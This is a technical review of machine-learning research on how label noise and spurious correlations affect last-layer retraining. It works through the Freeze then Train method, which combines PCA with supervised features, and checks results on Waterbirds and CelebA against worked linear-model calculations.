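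Ye and colleagues take this to mean that the error can be *a*/*s* times the optimum, so that retraining fails when core noise dominates. The factor limits that reading, because heavy core noise also shrinks the core weights that training produces, which can make the factor small. The optimum itself also gets worse as labels get noisier, as in the bottom row of the table.

Theorem 2 assumes that the part of the first layer that reads the core inputs has full column rank, an assumption that matters more for real networks. It means that no combination of features cancels the core part while leaving some of the spurious part. The only way to reproduce the core signal in full is then to scale up the trained final layer, which leaves the ratio *r* = *a*/*s* unchanged however many features there are. Ye and colleagues state that the assumption almost surely holds when the network has fewer features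 than inputs. But a matrix cannot have more independent columns than rows, so there must also be no more features than *core* inputs. A network with more features than that might be able to isolate the spurious part and subtract it. It is hard to know which case describes a ResNet-50, so the theorem is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how badly real networks will do.

### Supervised features against pretrained ones

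Ye and colleagues tested whether supervised training helps or harms the representation by making two classifiers from a network pretrained on ImageNet. One used the pretrained features unchanged. For the other, they first trained the network by ERM on the noisy training set. They then fitted a new final layer for each classifier on the same noisily labelled held-out images and measured how much accuracy changed when the ERM features replaced the pretrained ones.

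| Dataset | Core noise low | Core noise high |
|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | +6.7 points (core noise below spurious noise) | down to −12 points (core noise above spurious noise) |
| Waterbirds, worst group | +1.81 points (0% core noise) | −5.5 points (10% core noise) |
| CelebA, worst group | +2.5 points (0% core noise) | +0.5 points (10% core noise) |

On Dominoes, which shows the clearest pattern, ERM helps less as core noise rises or spurious noise falls, with the other held fixed. On Waterbirds, where spurious noise is 5%, ERM is already harmful at 6% core noise.

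That agrees well with the theory, perhaps more closely than we should expect. The error formula does not change suddenly at *a* = *s*, and the theorems compare ERM features with the best possible predictor, whereas the experiments compare them with pretrained features. The point where ERM starts to do harm must depend on how good the pretrained features were. They were very good for bird photographs. With ERM features and a new final layer, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 95.0% with correct labels and 87.6% at 10% core noise. Subtracting the changes in the table gives about 93% for the pretrained features in both cases.

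Both classifiers fitted their final layers to the same faulty held-out labels, and the one with pretrained features stayed near 93%, so most of ERM's fall from 95.0% to 87.6% must come from the features it learned. The held-out labels were less misleading than the training labels, however, because matching and mismatched backgrounds are equally common in the held-out set. The flips there affect about 10% of the images in every group and leave the background uninformative. In the training set, the same procedure mislabels nearly every image with a mismatched background.

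CelebA is a weaker test than Waterbirds, and the small change there tells us little about whether the core feature was recoverable. Ye and colleagues balanced the held-out images only by the spurious feature, which is gender in CelebA. That is enough for Waterbirds, because background and bird are already unrelated in the held-out set. But in the held-out CelebA images, about 85% of the women are blond and only 2% of the men. Equal numbers of men and women leave that correlation in place, so gender still helped the new final layer predict hair color.

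### Wrong labels in the retraining data

Retraining can also go wrong if the held-out data contain errors, such as incorrect group annotations. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, analyse a model in which the recorded background is wrong with probability *p* while the class label is correct. They prove that balancing the groups, by discarding or reweighting images, helps steadily less as *p* rises and does no better than ERM when *p* is one half.

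Even a small annotation error rate matters when exceptions are rare. Suppose 5% of held-out images are exceptions and 5% of background annotations are wrong. Then 4.75% of the images are correctly recorded exceptions (95% of 5%), and another 4.75% are ordinary images recorded as exceptions (5% of 95%). Half of the recorded exceptions are therefore ordinary images, so a set balanced using these annotations contains about 25% real exceptions instead of 50%.

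Their remedy, RAD, needs no group annotations for retraining. It fits a heavily penalised classifier that is likely to pick up only the spurious feature, treats the examples this classifier gets wrong as exceptions, and gives them extra weight. According to their paper, RAD beat methods that rely on group annotations even when only 5% of those annotations were wrong. But it depends on correct class labels, because a mislabelled ordinary image also looks like an exception.

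Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, started from networks trained on correct labels and randomly flipped a share of the labels used for retraining. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was as follows:

| Retraining method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-sized groups | 92.3% | 89.5% | 86.9% | 78.1% |
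| Reweighted groups | 91.6% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 84.8% |
| SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| RAD after label spreading | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* introduced SELF, and the version tested here retrains the last layer only on the misclassified examples with the highest loss. These are mostly exceptions when the labels are correct, but mostly mislabeled examples when some labels are flipped. The new layer then learns the wrong answers, which is why accuracy falls far below guessing. The methods in the first two rows had the advantage of correct group annotations, and their accuracy declined much more slowly.

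Label spreading repairs the labels before retraining. Each example takes the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the representation. If a bird's hundred nearest neighbours are all of its own kind and 20% of their labels are wrong, about eighty still have the correct label, so the bird gets the correct label too. This works when the representation groups the birds by kind, as it tends to after training on correct labels.

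Stromberg and colleagues expect it to hold more widely, citing earlier work in which representations were robust to label noise. Ye and colleagues' Waterbirds results suggest otherwise. The type of noise may explain the difference. Random flips leave the bird a better predictor than the background, while the flips in Ye and colleagues' training set eventually make the background the better predictor. Jo and colleagues report that the gains from label spreading shrink substantially when the noise affects the original training as well as the retraining. The gains shrink further when the errors are concentrated in minority groups, where a mislabelled bird's neighbours are likely to be mislabelled too and will outvote those with correct labels.

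## How does combining principal components with supervised features help?

Freeze then Train (FTT), the method of Ye and colleagues, gives the new final layer a second mixture of core and spurious features, which the layer can use to subtract the spurious part.

The training set alone cannot show which features will be useful later. They think another supervised method is unlikely to help, because it would still treat every label as correct, so they choose some of the features without looking at the labels.

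### The procedure

FTT starts with a network pretrained on a large dataset such as ImageNet. The final representation has *m* features, and the unsupervised fraction *p* is the share that comes from PCA. The numbers in brackets are for a ResNet-50 with *m* = 2,048 and *p* = 0.25, the value of *p* that Ye and colleagues use in their main comparisons.

1. Compute the pretrained network's representation of every training image.
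2. Run PCA on these representations, ignoring the labels, and keep the leading *pm* directions (512).
3. Freeze these features, so that neither the pretrained network nor the PCA directions change from here on.
4. Make a second copy of the pretrained network and give it (1 − *p*)*m* outputs (1,536).
5. Join the two sets of features into one list and put a single linear layer on top. Train the second copy and the linear layer together by ERM on the recorded labels.
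6. Apply last-layer retraining, with data from the setting where the classifier will be used.

Freezing is a common technique. *Transfer learning & fine-tuning*, a guide for the neural-network library Keras, recommends it to stop later training from destroying information in the old layers. In FTT, freezing protects the PCA features from the faulty labels. If these features could change during step 5, ERM would adjust them to predict the recorded labels, and they would drift towards the mixture that the supervised features already contain.

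The finished model is twice the size of the original because it contains both a frozen copy of the network and a trained one. Only one copy needs training, so Ye and colleagues count the same number of trained parameters as in ERM, and they found that each pass through the data took the same time and memory. Their count leaves out a matrix that the algorithm also trains to reduce the trained copy's 2,048 outputs to 1,536, which adds about three million parameters to a network of more than twenty million. PCA runs quickly on an ordinary processor, and a random sample of the images is enough if the training set is very large. Most of the extra computation comes when the model is used, because every new image has to pass through both copies.

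PCA and ERM are the simplest choices for the two stages, and other unsupervised and supervised methods could replace them. REFINE, a later method described in *Residual Feature Integration is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer* (2025), has nearly the same architecture but aims to prevent negative transfer, which occurs when reusing a pretrained model makes the result worse. It freezes the whole pretrained representation, without PCA, and trains a new network alongside it under a shared linear layer.

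The error bound for REFINE has two terms. The first is the error from learning weights for the frozen features, which is proportional to the number of those features times (log *n*)/*n* for *n* training examples. The second is the error from learning whatever the frozen features miss. It falls more slowly as *n* grows, but it is small if they miss little. The bound describes how much data such a joint model needs, whereas the theory of FTT assumes unlimited data. It does not explain why the combination should help when a correlation no longer holds.

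### Cancelling the spurious part

The linear model from the previous sections shows how the combination helps. The numbers below are new calculations in that model, not results from Ye and colleagues. As before, *c* is the core signal and *z* is the spurious feature, with *v* = 1, *s* = 0.05 and *a* = 0.2.

Supervised training produces 0.2*c* + 0.8*z*, which is proportional to *c* + 4*z*. PCA depends only on how the two measurements vary. In the training data, *c* has variance 1, *z* has variance *v* + *a* + *s* = 1.25, and their covariance is 1. The direction of greatest variance is about *c* + 1.13*z*, and it accounts for 95% of the total variance. PCA gives the two measurements similar weights because they have similar variances and mostly rise and fall together.

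Each feature on its own contains some of the spurious part. But four times the principal component minus 1.13 times the supervised feature gives

4(*c* + 1.13*z*) − 1.13(*c* + 4*z*) ≈ 2.87*c*

and the spurious part has gone. To recover *c* at its proper size, the new layer gives the principal component a weight of about 1.40 and the supervised feature a weight of about −0.40. The table gives the lowest error each set of features allows after retraining, using the error formula for mixed features from the previous section.

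| Features available | Mixture | Error after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised feature | *c* + 4*z* | 0.322 |
| Leading principal component | *c* + 1.13*z* | 0.130 |
| Both | *c* | 0.100 |

An error of 0.100 is the lowest possible, since it is half the core noise. The combination does better than either feature alone because it gives the supervised feature a negative weight. Subtracting that feature helps here mainly because it contains so much of the spurious part.

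Label errors still affect PCA slightly in this model, because *z* copies the recorded label and varies more as the labels get worse. As *a* rises from 0 to 0.5, the amount of *z* per unit of *c* rises from 1.03 to 1.31 in the principal component and from 0 to 10 in the supervised feature.

With only two measurements, however, the cancellation is trivial. Almost any second feature would have worked, because any two different mixtures of *c* and *z* are enough to work out both, just as two equations determine two unknowns. A real representation has hundreds or thousands of measurements, and a second feature picked at random would contain a little of most of them. Using it to cancel the spurious part would also bring in those other measurements.

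### Theorem 3

Ye and colleagues prove that PCA supplies a suitable mixture in the general case. Their model has many core and many spurious measurements. The label depends on a single sum of the core measurements, weighted by β, and during training it shows up in the spurious measurements along a single pattern, γ. Supervised training again finds a mixture of β and γ in the proportion *s* to *a*. To cancel γ without adding anything irrelevant, the new layer needs a second mixture of only β and γ.

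Theorem 3 states that after retraining, the error of FTT is at most the optimum, *a*/2, plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the training time. Among other assumptions, the theorem uses the same idealised linear network as the two theorems about ERM.

- The core signal β lies within the *k* core directions of greatest variance, and the variance along each of these exceeds both *a* and *s*.
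- PCA keeps more than *k* features, which means that *p* is greater than *k*/*m*.
- The trained features go on contributing to the output and never shrink to nothing.
- The core noise does not equal one particular value, discussed below.

The theorem depends mainly on its requirements for the core signal and *p*. With 512 principal components, it covers a core signal that lies in the *k* leading directions for *k* up to 511, but *k* is hard to know for photographs. The theory applies PCA directly to the measurements in the model, whereas the algorithm applies it to a pretrained network's output, so the output features that encode the bird's shape must vary a lot from picture to picture. Ye and colleagues accept that a core feature may be too complex for any unsupervised method to find, and they expect FTT to behave much like ERM in that case.

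Lemma 6 shows that the PCA features contain the second mixture. Its proof sorts the directions found by PCA into three groups:

- directions among the spurious measurements that have nothing to do with the label, each with variance *s*
- core directions outside the leading *k*, each with less variance than any of the leading ones
- *k* + 1 directions that combine the leading core directions with γ

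Of the *k* + 1 combined directions, *k* have at least as much variance as the weakest leading core direction, which has more variance than anything in the other two groups. PCA therefore picks these *k* first. They span all but one dimension of a (*k* + 1)-dimensional space that also contains the plane of all mixtures of β and γ, so their span and that plane share at least a line. When *k* = 2, the two principal components span a plane that meets the plane of mixtures in a line, as a floor meets a wall. The principal components can therefore represent a mixture of β and γ with nothing else in it.

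Ye and colleagues write the mixture as β + *c*₁γ. Their equations give *c*₁ = (*a* + *s*)/μ − 1, where μ is the variance along the one direction the leading components miss, and *c*₁ is always above 1. In the example, μ is 0.117, so *c*₁ is 0.25/0.117 − 1 ≈ 1.13, as before.

In Lemma 7, supervised training gives αβ + (1 − α)γ in the limit, where α = *s*/(*a* + *s*). The new layer multiplies this mixture by *c*₁/(*c*₁α − (1 − α)) and subtracts the PCA mixture multiplied by (1 − α)/(*c*₁α − (1 − α)). The γ parts cancel, leaving exactly β. The supervised mixture is the output of the whole trained model, which the new layer can always reproduce by using the old weights, so the trained features only have to supply the part of the mixture that the frozen features lack.

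### Keeping too few components, or enough to manage without labels

A larger example shows why *p* must exceed *k*/*m*. Suppose the core signal depends equally on two directions, with variances 2 and 1, so that *k* = 2. The noises are the same as before, and the data may contain any number of other low-variance measurements. The figures below are again a new calculation.

| Features available | Error after retraining |
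|---|---|
| Supervised feature | 0.361 |
| First principal component | 0.235 |
| First principal component and supervised feature | 0.225 |
| First two principal components | 0.129 |
| First two principal components and supervised feature | 0.100 |

The first principal component gives the stronger core direction about 3.4 times the weight of the weaker one, but the label depends on both equally. Subtracting the supervised feature from this component removes the spurious part but leaves the core signal distorted, so combining the two barely helps. Adding the second component makes it possible to cancel the distortion too, and the error drops to the optimum. The proof of Lemma 6 needs only *k* components, one fewer than the theorem requires.

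Ye and colleagues argue that FTT can also beat PCA alone, because PCA features cannot reach the best possible error. However, their list of directions allows an exception. The first two components miss only one useful direction, whose variance here is 0.119. If no other remaining direction varies more, this one is the third principal component, and three components isolate the core signal without any supervised feature. This can happen only when core noise is larger than spurious noise. Otherwise, the missing direction varies less than all the irrelevant spurious ones, so it comes after them in PCA's ordering.

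Many things vary in photographs, so the missing direction could be very far down the list of principal components even when the labels are bad. Supervised training uses the labels to find the mixture it needs directly. The labels are useful even though they are wrong, because the new layer can subtract a mixture dominated by the spurious feature.

### When the two mixtures are nearly alike

The cancellation fails if supervised training and PCA arrive at the same mixture. This is the value of core noise that Theorem 3 excludes. With one core signal it is

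*a* = *vs*/(*v* − *s*)

which is about 0.053 when *v* = 1 and *s* = 0.05. Both features are then *c* + 1.05*z*, the new layer has nothing to subtract, and the error after retraining is about twice the optimum. Ye and colleagues point out that the noise will almost never equal this value exactly. But the excluded value lies just above the spurious noise, and values near it are a problem too.

At *a* = 0.06, for example, the supervised feature is *c* + 1.2*z* and the principal component is *c* + 1.06*z*. The new layer can still isolate *c*, but only with weights of about 8.4 and −7.4, compared with 1.40 and −0.40 at *a* = 0.2. These larger weights also magnify the error left by stopping training early. The bound in Lemma 7 contains the square of the multiplier on the trained output, and that square rises from about 4 at *a* = 0.2 to about 260 at *a* = 0.06.

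Penalties on large weights add to the difficulty. Ye and colleagues drop the absolute-weight penalty that Kirichenko and colleagues used, because it slowed retraining and helped little, but they still tune the strength of an ordinary penalty when they fit the new layer. Holstege and colleagues show that a penalty on squared weights penalizes directions more heavily when the data vary little along them. Such a direction needs a larger weight to make a given contribution to the output, so the penalty for that contribution is inversely proportional to the variance.

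The cancellation depends on such a direction. In the main example, the difference between the two features is 2.87*z*, which has a variance of 0.41 in use, while their sum has a variance of 5.3. A contribution from the difference therefore incurs about thirteen times the penalty of an equal contribution from the sum. At *a* = 0.06 the ratio is roughly four thousand, so even a light penalty could stop the new layer from using the difference. The layer would then use something close to the principal component alone, with an error of about 0.056 instead of 0.030.

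Whitening, which rescales every direction to equal variance, removes this obstacle. Holstege and colleagues found that whitening the representation before last-layer retraining improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, while the change on CelebA was not statistically significant. They tested it on features from ordinary supervised training, so its effect on FTT is uncertain. When images are scarce, some directions appear to have almost no variance, and whitening amplifies what may be pure noise. Holstege and colleagues reduce this risk by adjusting the estimated variances before rescaling.

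### A robust representation and a robust classifier

With FTT, the classifier still uses the spurious feature during training. Before step 6, its output converges to the same mixed predictor that ERM finds, 0.2*c* + 0.8*z* in the example. In the linear model, only one predictor has the lowest training error, and adding frozen features does not change it. The trained features and the linear layer adjust until the whole model reaches that predictor.

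Someone who skipped the retraining would therefore gain nothing in this model. ERM and FTT would give the same output for every input, and in use both would miss the core signal by the same average squared error of 0.67. No comparison of their predictions could show which had the better representation. The difference appears only after each gets a new final layer, when the error is 0.322 for ERM and 0.100 for FTT. (Real networks stop training before they converge, so their outputs need not match so exactly.)

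A representation is robust if some final layer can use it to predict the label well without relying on the spurious feature, while a classifier is robust if its actual final layer does this. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* separates the two by retraining the last layer to measure how much core information a representation contains. Theorem 3 is about the representation, and Ye and colleagues likewise report FTT's accuracy after retraining.

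The classifier's robustness has to come from the retraining data. Hill and colleagues found that retraining helps mainly through better group balance, which gives no reason to think that fitting a new layer favours core features by itself.

The same holds for a new layer trained on FTT features, since it can use both the core feature and the spurious one. Suppose the link between the spurious feature *z* and the recorded label *y* is half as strong in the retraining data as it was before, so that *z* = ½*y* + *u*, where *u* is the spurious noise. With *a* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.05, the best weights for those data are 0.5 on the core signal and 1 on the spurious feature. If the link then disappears, the average squared error in predicting the core signal is 0.30, compared with 0.67 before retraining and zero after retraining on fully balanced data. If the retraining data instead have a quarter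 of the original link, the error is about 0.07.

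## When do unsupervised features become preferable as label noise rises?

In the previous section's main example, the leading principal component allowed a lower error after retraining than the supervised feature did (0.130 against 0.322). With cleaner labels, the supervised feature does better. For the linear model with one core signal and one spurious feature, we can derive the exact amount of core noise at which the order switches. The derivation below is new and does not come from Ye and colleagues.

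### The crossing point in the linear model

Each feature is a mixture *c* + *rz*, and its error after retraining is ½[*a* + *v*·*r*²*s*/(*v* + *r*²*s*)]. This error grows with *r*, so the feature with the smaller *r* is better. For the supervised feature, *r* = *a*/*s*.

The principal component's ratio depends on how the two measurements vary in training. The core signal has variance *v*, the spurious feature has variance *v* + *a* + *s*, and their covariance is *v*. A direction that combines them in the ratio 1 to *r* is a principal direction if the covariance matrix only stretches it, by some factor μ:

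- *v* + *vr* = μ
- *v* + (*v* + *a* + *s*)*r* = μ*r*

Substituting the first equation into the second gives *vr*² − (*a* + *s*)*r* − *v* = 0. The positive solution belongs to the leading component:

*r* = *t* + √(*t*² + 1), where *t* = (*a* + *s*)/(2*v*)

PCA alone wins when this number is smaller than *a*/*s*. For positive *r*, the quadratic is negative below its solution and positive above it, so it is enough to put *r* = *a*/*s* into the quadratic and ask when the result is positive. After dividing out the common factor *a* + *s*, the condition is

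*a*(*v* − *s*) > *vs*

If *v* is larger than *s*, PCA alone therefore wins once *a* exceeds *vs*/(*v* − *s*). If *v* is no larger than *s*, the left side is never positive, so PCA alone never wins.

With *v* = 1 and *s* = 0.05, the threshold is about 0.053.

| Core noise *a* | *r*, supervised | *r*, principal component | Error, supervised | Error, principal component | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
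| 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.03 | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.025 |
| 0.053 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.08 | 0.133 | 0.077 | 0.050 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.13 | 0.322 | 0.130 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.31 | 0.667 | 0.290 | 0.250 |

The principal component is never a very good feature here. Its ratio is always above 1, so it contains more of the spurious feature than of the core signal, and with nearly clean labels its error is six times the lowest possible. PCA still does better at high noise because its avoidable error (the difference from the last column) stays between 0.025 and 0.040, while that of the supervised feature climbs from 0.001 to more than 0.4.

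The crossing point is also the value of core noise that Theorem 3 excludes, where the two features are the same mixture. Classifiers near that point need large, opposing weights, which a few hundred held-out images would estimate poorly because many different pairs fit almost equally well. Large weights also magnify the traces of irrelevant measurements that a limited training set leaves in each feature. If those traces are independent in the two features, the weights needed at *a* = 0.06 multiply their variance by about 125, compared with about 2 at *a* = 0.2.

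### Why the variance of the core feature matters

The threshold is close to *s* only when the core signal varies a lot. It is 5% above *s* when *v* is twenty times *s*, and double *s* when *v* is twice *s*. For very noisy labels, the principal component's ratio approaches *a*/*v* and the supervised ratio is *a*/*s*, so PCA's advantage depends on whether the core signal varies more than the spurious noise. If the core signal varies little, PCA follows the spurious feature even more closely than supervised training would. With *v* = *s* = 0.05 and *a* = 0.2, for example, the ratios are 5.2 for PCA and 4 for the supervised feature, and neither recovers much of the core signal.

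Variance also depends on the units of measurement. Ye and colleagues fix the units in their theory by giving the spurious pattern a length of 1. Suppose instead that every value of the spurious feature is *g* times as large. Supervised training with unlimited data compensates by making the weight *g* times smaller, and its predictions stay the same. PCA has no way to compensate. Repeating the derivation gives the same threshold with *s* replaced by *g*²*s*:

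*a* > *v*·*g*²*s*/(*v* − *g*²*s*)

Doubling the scale of the spurious feature raises the threshold in the example from 0.053 to 0.25. At five times the scale, *g*²*s* is 1.25, which exceeds *v*, so PCA alone is never preferable. At that scale and *a* = 0.2, the principal component is about *c* + 31*z* in the original units of *z*.

Holstege and colleagues also use a factor of five in their artificial data. Their remedy is whitening. They prove that when there are more irrelevant measurements than examples, the weights of a classifier fitted to whitened data settle at values in which the spurious feature's scale cancels out. For the noise levels in their simulation, where the spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of training examples, their formula gives the core feature a weight of 0.97. A spurious feature of typical size contributes only about 0.02 to the output, whatever its scale.

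However, whitening can't fix the choice of principal components, because it makes all directions vary equally and so leaves no leading ones to keep. It suits a final layer that uses the whole representation. Holstege and colleagues cite earlier work in which whitening made ordinary generalisation worse because it discards information about which directions vary most. The labels in their simulation are also correct, so the simulation doesn't show how whitening performs under core noise.

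### The unsupervised fraction on Waterbirds and CelebA

Ye and colleagues varied the unsupervised fraction *p* on both datasets and retrained the last layer each time. These are the worst-group accuracies, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Features | 0% core noise | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM (*p* = 0) | 95.0 | 93.6 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 88.5 | 87.6 |
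| | *p* = 0.25 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 92.9 | 92.8 | 92.7 | 92.4 |
| | *p* = 0.5 | 94.8 | 94.3 | 93.2 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 93.1 |
| | *p* = 0.75 | 94.6 | 94.1 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| | PCA alone (*p* = 1) | 93.2 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 92.7 | 93.1 |
| CelebA | ERM (*p* = 0) | 95.0 | 95.2 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| | *p* = 0.25 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 94.4 | 94.0 | 93.1 |
| | *p* = 0.5 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 94.4 | 94.1 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
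| | *p* = 0.75 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 94.1 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| | PCA alone (*p* = 1) | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.0 | 92.2 | 92.3 | 91.9 |

The results on Waterbirds are similar to those in the linear model. ERM loses more than seven points as core noise rises to 10%, while PCA alone stays at about 93%. Linear interpolation between the results at 4% and 6% core noise suggests that PCA overtakes ERM at about 4.2%, close to the spurious noise of 5%.

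At every noise level on CelebA, PCA alone is the worst choice and *p* = 0.25 is the best or joint best. ERM's lead over PCA alone shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.5 as noise rises, so PCA alone might overtake ERM beyond 10%. But the order did not change when core noise passed spurious noise, which is about 6% here.

Ye and colleagues say that more unsupervised methods do better on Waterbirds as noise increases. This is a fair summary, since the best *p* rises from 0 with correct labels to 0.5 at 2% noise and 0.75 at 4%. Above that, the best value varies and the differences between the unsupervised fractions are small. The trend doesn't hold on CelebA. People who must choose *p* without knowing how noisy their labels are will probably find it more useful to know that the exact value matters little. At any one noise level on Waterbirds, the three intermediate values are within 0.8 points of each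 other. The published averages don't include a measure of spread, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

At 4% noise on Waterbirds, the best mixture beats both ERM and PCA alone by at least 0.9 points, the largest such gain at any noise level on that dataset, though picking the best of three mixtures inflates this figure somewhat. This contradicts the linear model, which predicts that combining the two features is of little practical help near the crossing, where they nearly coincide. With thousands of features, two representations can reach the same accuracy and still contain different information, which is impossible with one feature each.

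### What PCA alone means at p = 1

The rows for PCA alone are a less direct test of PCA than their name suggests. At *p* = 1, PCA keeps as many directions as a ResNet-50 has features (2,048), so it rotates the pretrained representation without discarding anything. The published results are consistent with this. On Waterbirds, ERM beats PCA alone by 1.8 points with correct labels and trails it by 5.5 points at 10% noise. Ye and colleagues separately measured the same gaps between ERM features and untouched pretrained ones.

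These rows therefore show when pretrained features beat features trained on the noisy labels, but they can't show whether the directions of largest variance are the right ones to keep.

Keeping every direction also weakens the comparison with the crossing derived above, where PCA kept one component out of two. With both components, the new layer could recover the core signal exactly at every noise level, and PCA would never lose to supervised training. On Waterbirds the pretrained features lose when the labels are correct, so they must have a weakness that the linear model leaves out. They may lack details that distinguish these birds, which training on correct labels can add. They may also be harder to use, since the new layer has 2,048 weights to fit from a balanced set of about 1,200 images, and Ye and colleagues set aside part of the held-out data to tune the penalty.

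### Why the crossing on Waterbirds is near 5%

The threshold of 0.053 is a variance, so it does not mean 5.3% of labels. The distribution of label flips on Waterbirds offers a more direct explanation, which also relies on new calculations.

In the 4,555 training images whose background matches the bird, the recorded label agrees with both or with neither. Only the 240 exceptions, where the bird and background conflict, can therefore lead training to favor one feature over the other. Half of all the flips fall on these exceptions, so as core noise rises, their recorded labels switch from matching the bird to matching the background.

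| Core noise | Exceptions labelled by the bird | Exceptions labelled by the background |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 240 | 0 |
| 4% | 144 | 96 |
| 5% | 120 | 120 |
| 6% | 96 | 144 |
| 10% | 0 | 240 |

When the bird and background indicate different labels, the training label matches the bird more often if core noise is below 5%, and the background more often if it is above 5%. ERM's accuracy also falls fastest around this threshold, between 4% and 8% core noise.

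This explains why supervised features get worse around 5% noise, but the crossing point also depends on the quality of the pretrained features. If the pretrained features had reached only 90%, the crossing would have fallen between 6% and 8% with the same ERM results. Its close match with the spurious noise is partly luck, so core noise above spurious noise is better treated as evidence that a supervised representation is at risk than as an exact rule for switching to unsupervised features.

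The same count on CelebA gives a tipping point of 5.7%. The reduced training set has 5,440 exceptions (non-blond women and blond men) among 95,194 images, and at 10% core noise about 4,760 of them have labels that follow gender. ERM still slightly outperforms the pretrained features. The held-out CelebA images keep most of the link between gender and hair colour, so a representation that favours gender loses less there. The training set is also twenty times as large as that of Waterbirds, which should reduce the harm from memorisation according to Qiao and Low's theory. The pretrained features may also be less useful for classifying hair colour than birds, since they trail ERM by 2.5 points even with correct labels.

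### An encoder that already represents the core feature

PCA can only recombine what the encoder (the network that turns a picture into its representation) has already computed. An untrained network's outputs vary from picture to picture, but nothing makes their main directions of variation correspond to kinds of bird. For such a network, Ye and colleagues suggest learning the features with another unsupervised method, such as contrastive learning.

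The protection on Waterbirds therefore comes from ImageNet as much as from PCA. The network was trained to recognise objects, including birds, using ImageNet's own labels before any of the flipped labels were introduced. For a task unlike the pretraining data, such as classifying an unusual kind of medical scan, the frozen features might contain little information about the core feature, no matter how many of them the user keeps.

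Ye and colleagues also tested how many directions are necessary. After training, they applied PCA to all the FTT features and retrained the last layer on only the leading directions. With 64 directions, worst-group accuracy averaged across noise levels was 93.2% on Waterbirds and 94.2% on CelebA, compared with 93.1% and 94.5% with all the features, and fitting the new layer was 3.9 times faster. The information that matters for these tasks therefore lies in the high-variance directions. However, three quarters of the features had by then been trained with labels, which probably increased the variance of the directions that predict those labels. The result is weaker evidence about the pretrained representation, where FTT makes its selection.

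### Spurious features among the leading components

A background that differs from picture to picture also has a large variance, and PCA cannot distinguish it from a core feature. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) used PCA to find hundreds of spurious features in ImageNet.

They worked class by class with a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input.

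1. For each training image of a class, such as hummingbirds, they multiplied each of the network's 2,048 features by the weight that the final layer gives it for that class.
2. They ran PCA on the results, so each component describes one way in which images of that class differ in their evidence for it.
3. For each of the leading 128 components, they started from a plain grey picture and altered it slightly to increase that component's contribution as much as possible.
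4. They kept the ten components per class whose altered pictures the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence.
5. A person looked at the altered picture and the five training images with the largest contributions, along with maps of the pixels responsible, and marked the component if these showed something other than the object itself.

After a second person checked the marked components, 322 remained, across 233 of the 1,000 classes. The second component for hummingbirds corresponds to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of the training images. Other components correspond to graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus leaves for koalas. Neuhaus and colleagues call such a feature harmful if it alone is enough to make the network predict the class. They confirmed this effect with real photographs, including some of bees on a feeder that the network and three other ImageNet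 classifiers labelled as hummingbirds.

This is strong evidence that directions of large variance can be spurious, but it doesn't show how often the PCA features in FTT are. Neuhaus and colleagues searched for harmful components and selected those that produced confident predictions. Their PCA also used labels, to sort the images by class and through the weights of the final layer, whereas FTT applies PCA to all the training images together.

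Keeping a spurious direction isn't necessarily a disadvantage, because a final layer can ignore or subtract a feature that has its own direction. Neuhaus and colleagues did something similar using components that human labellers had marked as spurious. The network's score for a class is the sum of its components' contributions plus a constant, so they set the positive contributions of the marked components to zero. They tested the change on images that contain only the spurious feature, for 100 of the features they had found. They measured how often the network gives a real image of the class a higher probability than one of these images (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The average rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while accuracy on ImageNet's usual test images fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. FTT has no human labellers, so its final layer has to learn from the retraining data which features to discount.

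### When the signal lies in a small component

Statisticians have argued for decades about a related problem in principal component regression, which replaces the original measurements with their leading principal components and then fits an ordinary linear regression. Mosteller and Tukey defended dropping the low-variance components in a 1977 textbook, on the grounds that nature is "tricky, but not downright mean". Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, replied with four examples in which low-variance components were important for predicting the outcome.

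The clearest example is predicting the height of the cloud base above an airport. The measurements include the surface air temperature and the dew point, the temperature at which that air would be saturated with water. The two usually rise and fall together, so the leading component is roughly their sum, which reflects how warm the day is. But cloud height depends on humidity, which depends on the difference between them. In data from Cardiff Airport for 1966 to 1973, which also included sea temperature, the last component was approximately this difference. It accounted for 0.4% of the total variation and was easily the best predictor of cloud height.

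Jolliffe's other examples come from published studies. One used ten weather variables to predict when the monsoon would begin. Its smallest component, with under 1% of the variance, was the third most important. In a chemical engineering dataset, a component with 0.06% of the variance belonged in the equation.

*Principal Fitted Components for Dimension Reduction in Regression* (2009) traces the general objection to principal components back to Cox in 1968: an analyst computes them without looking at the response, so the leading ones need not contain the information about it. The paper proposes components adapted to the response, which also makes the result independent of the units of measurement. If the recorded labels are wrong, however, components adapted to them could favour the background again.

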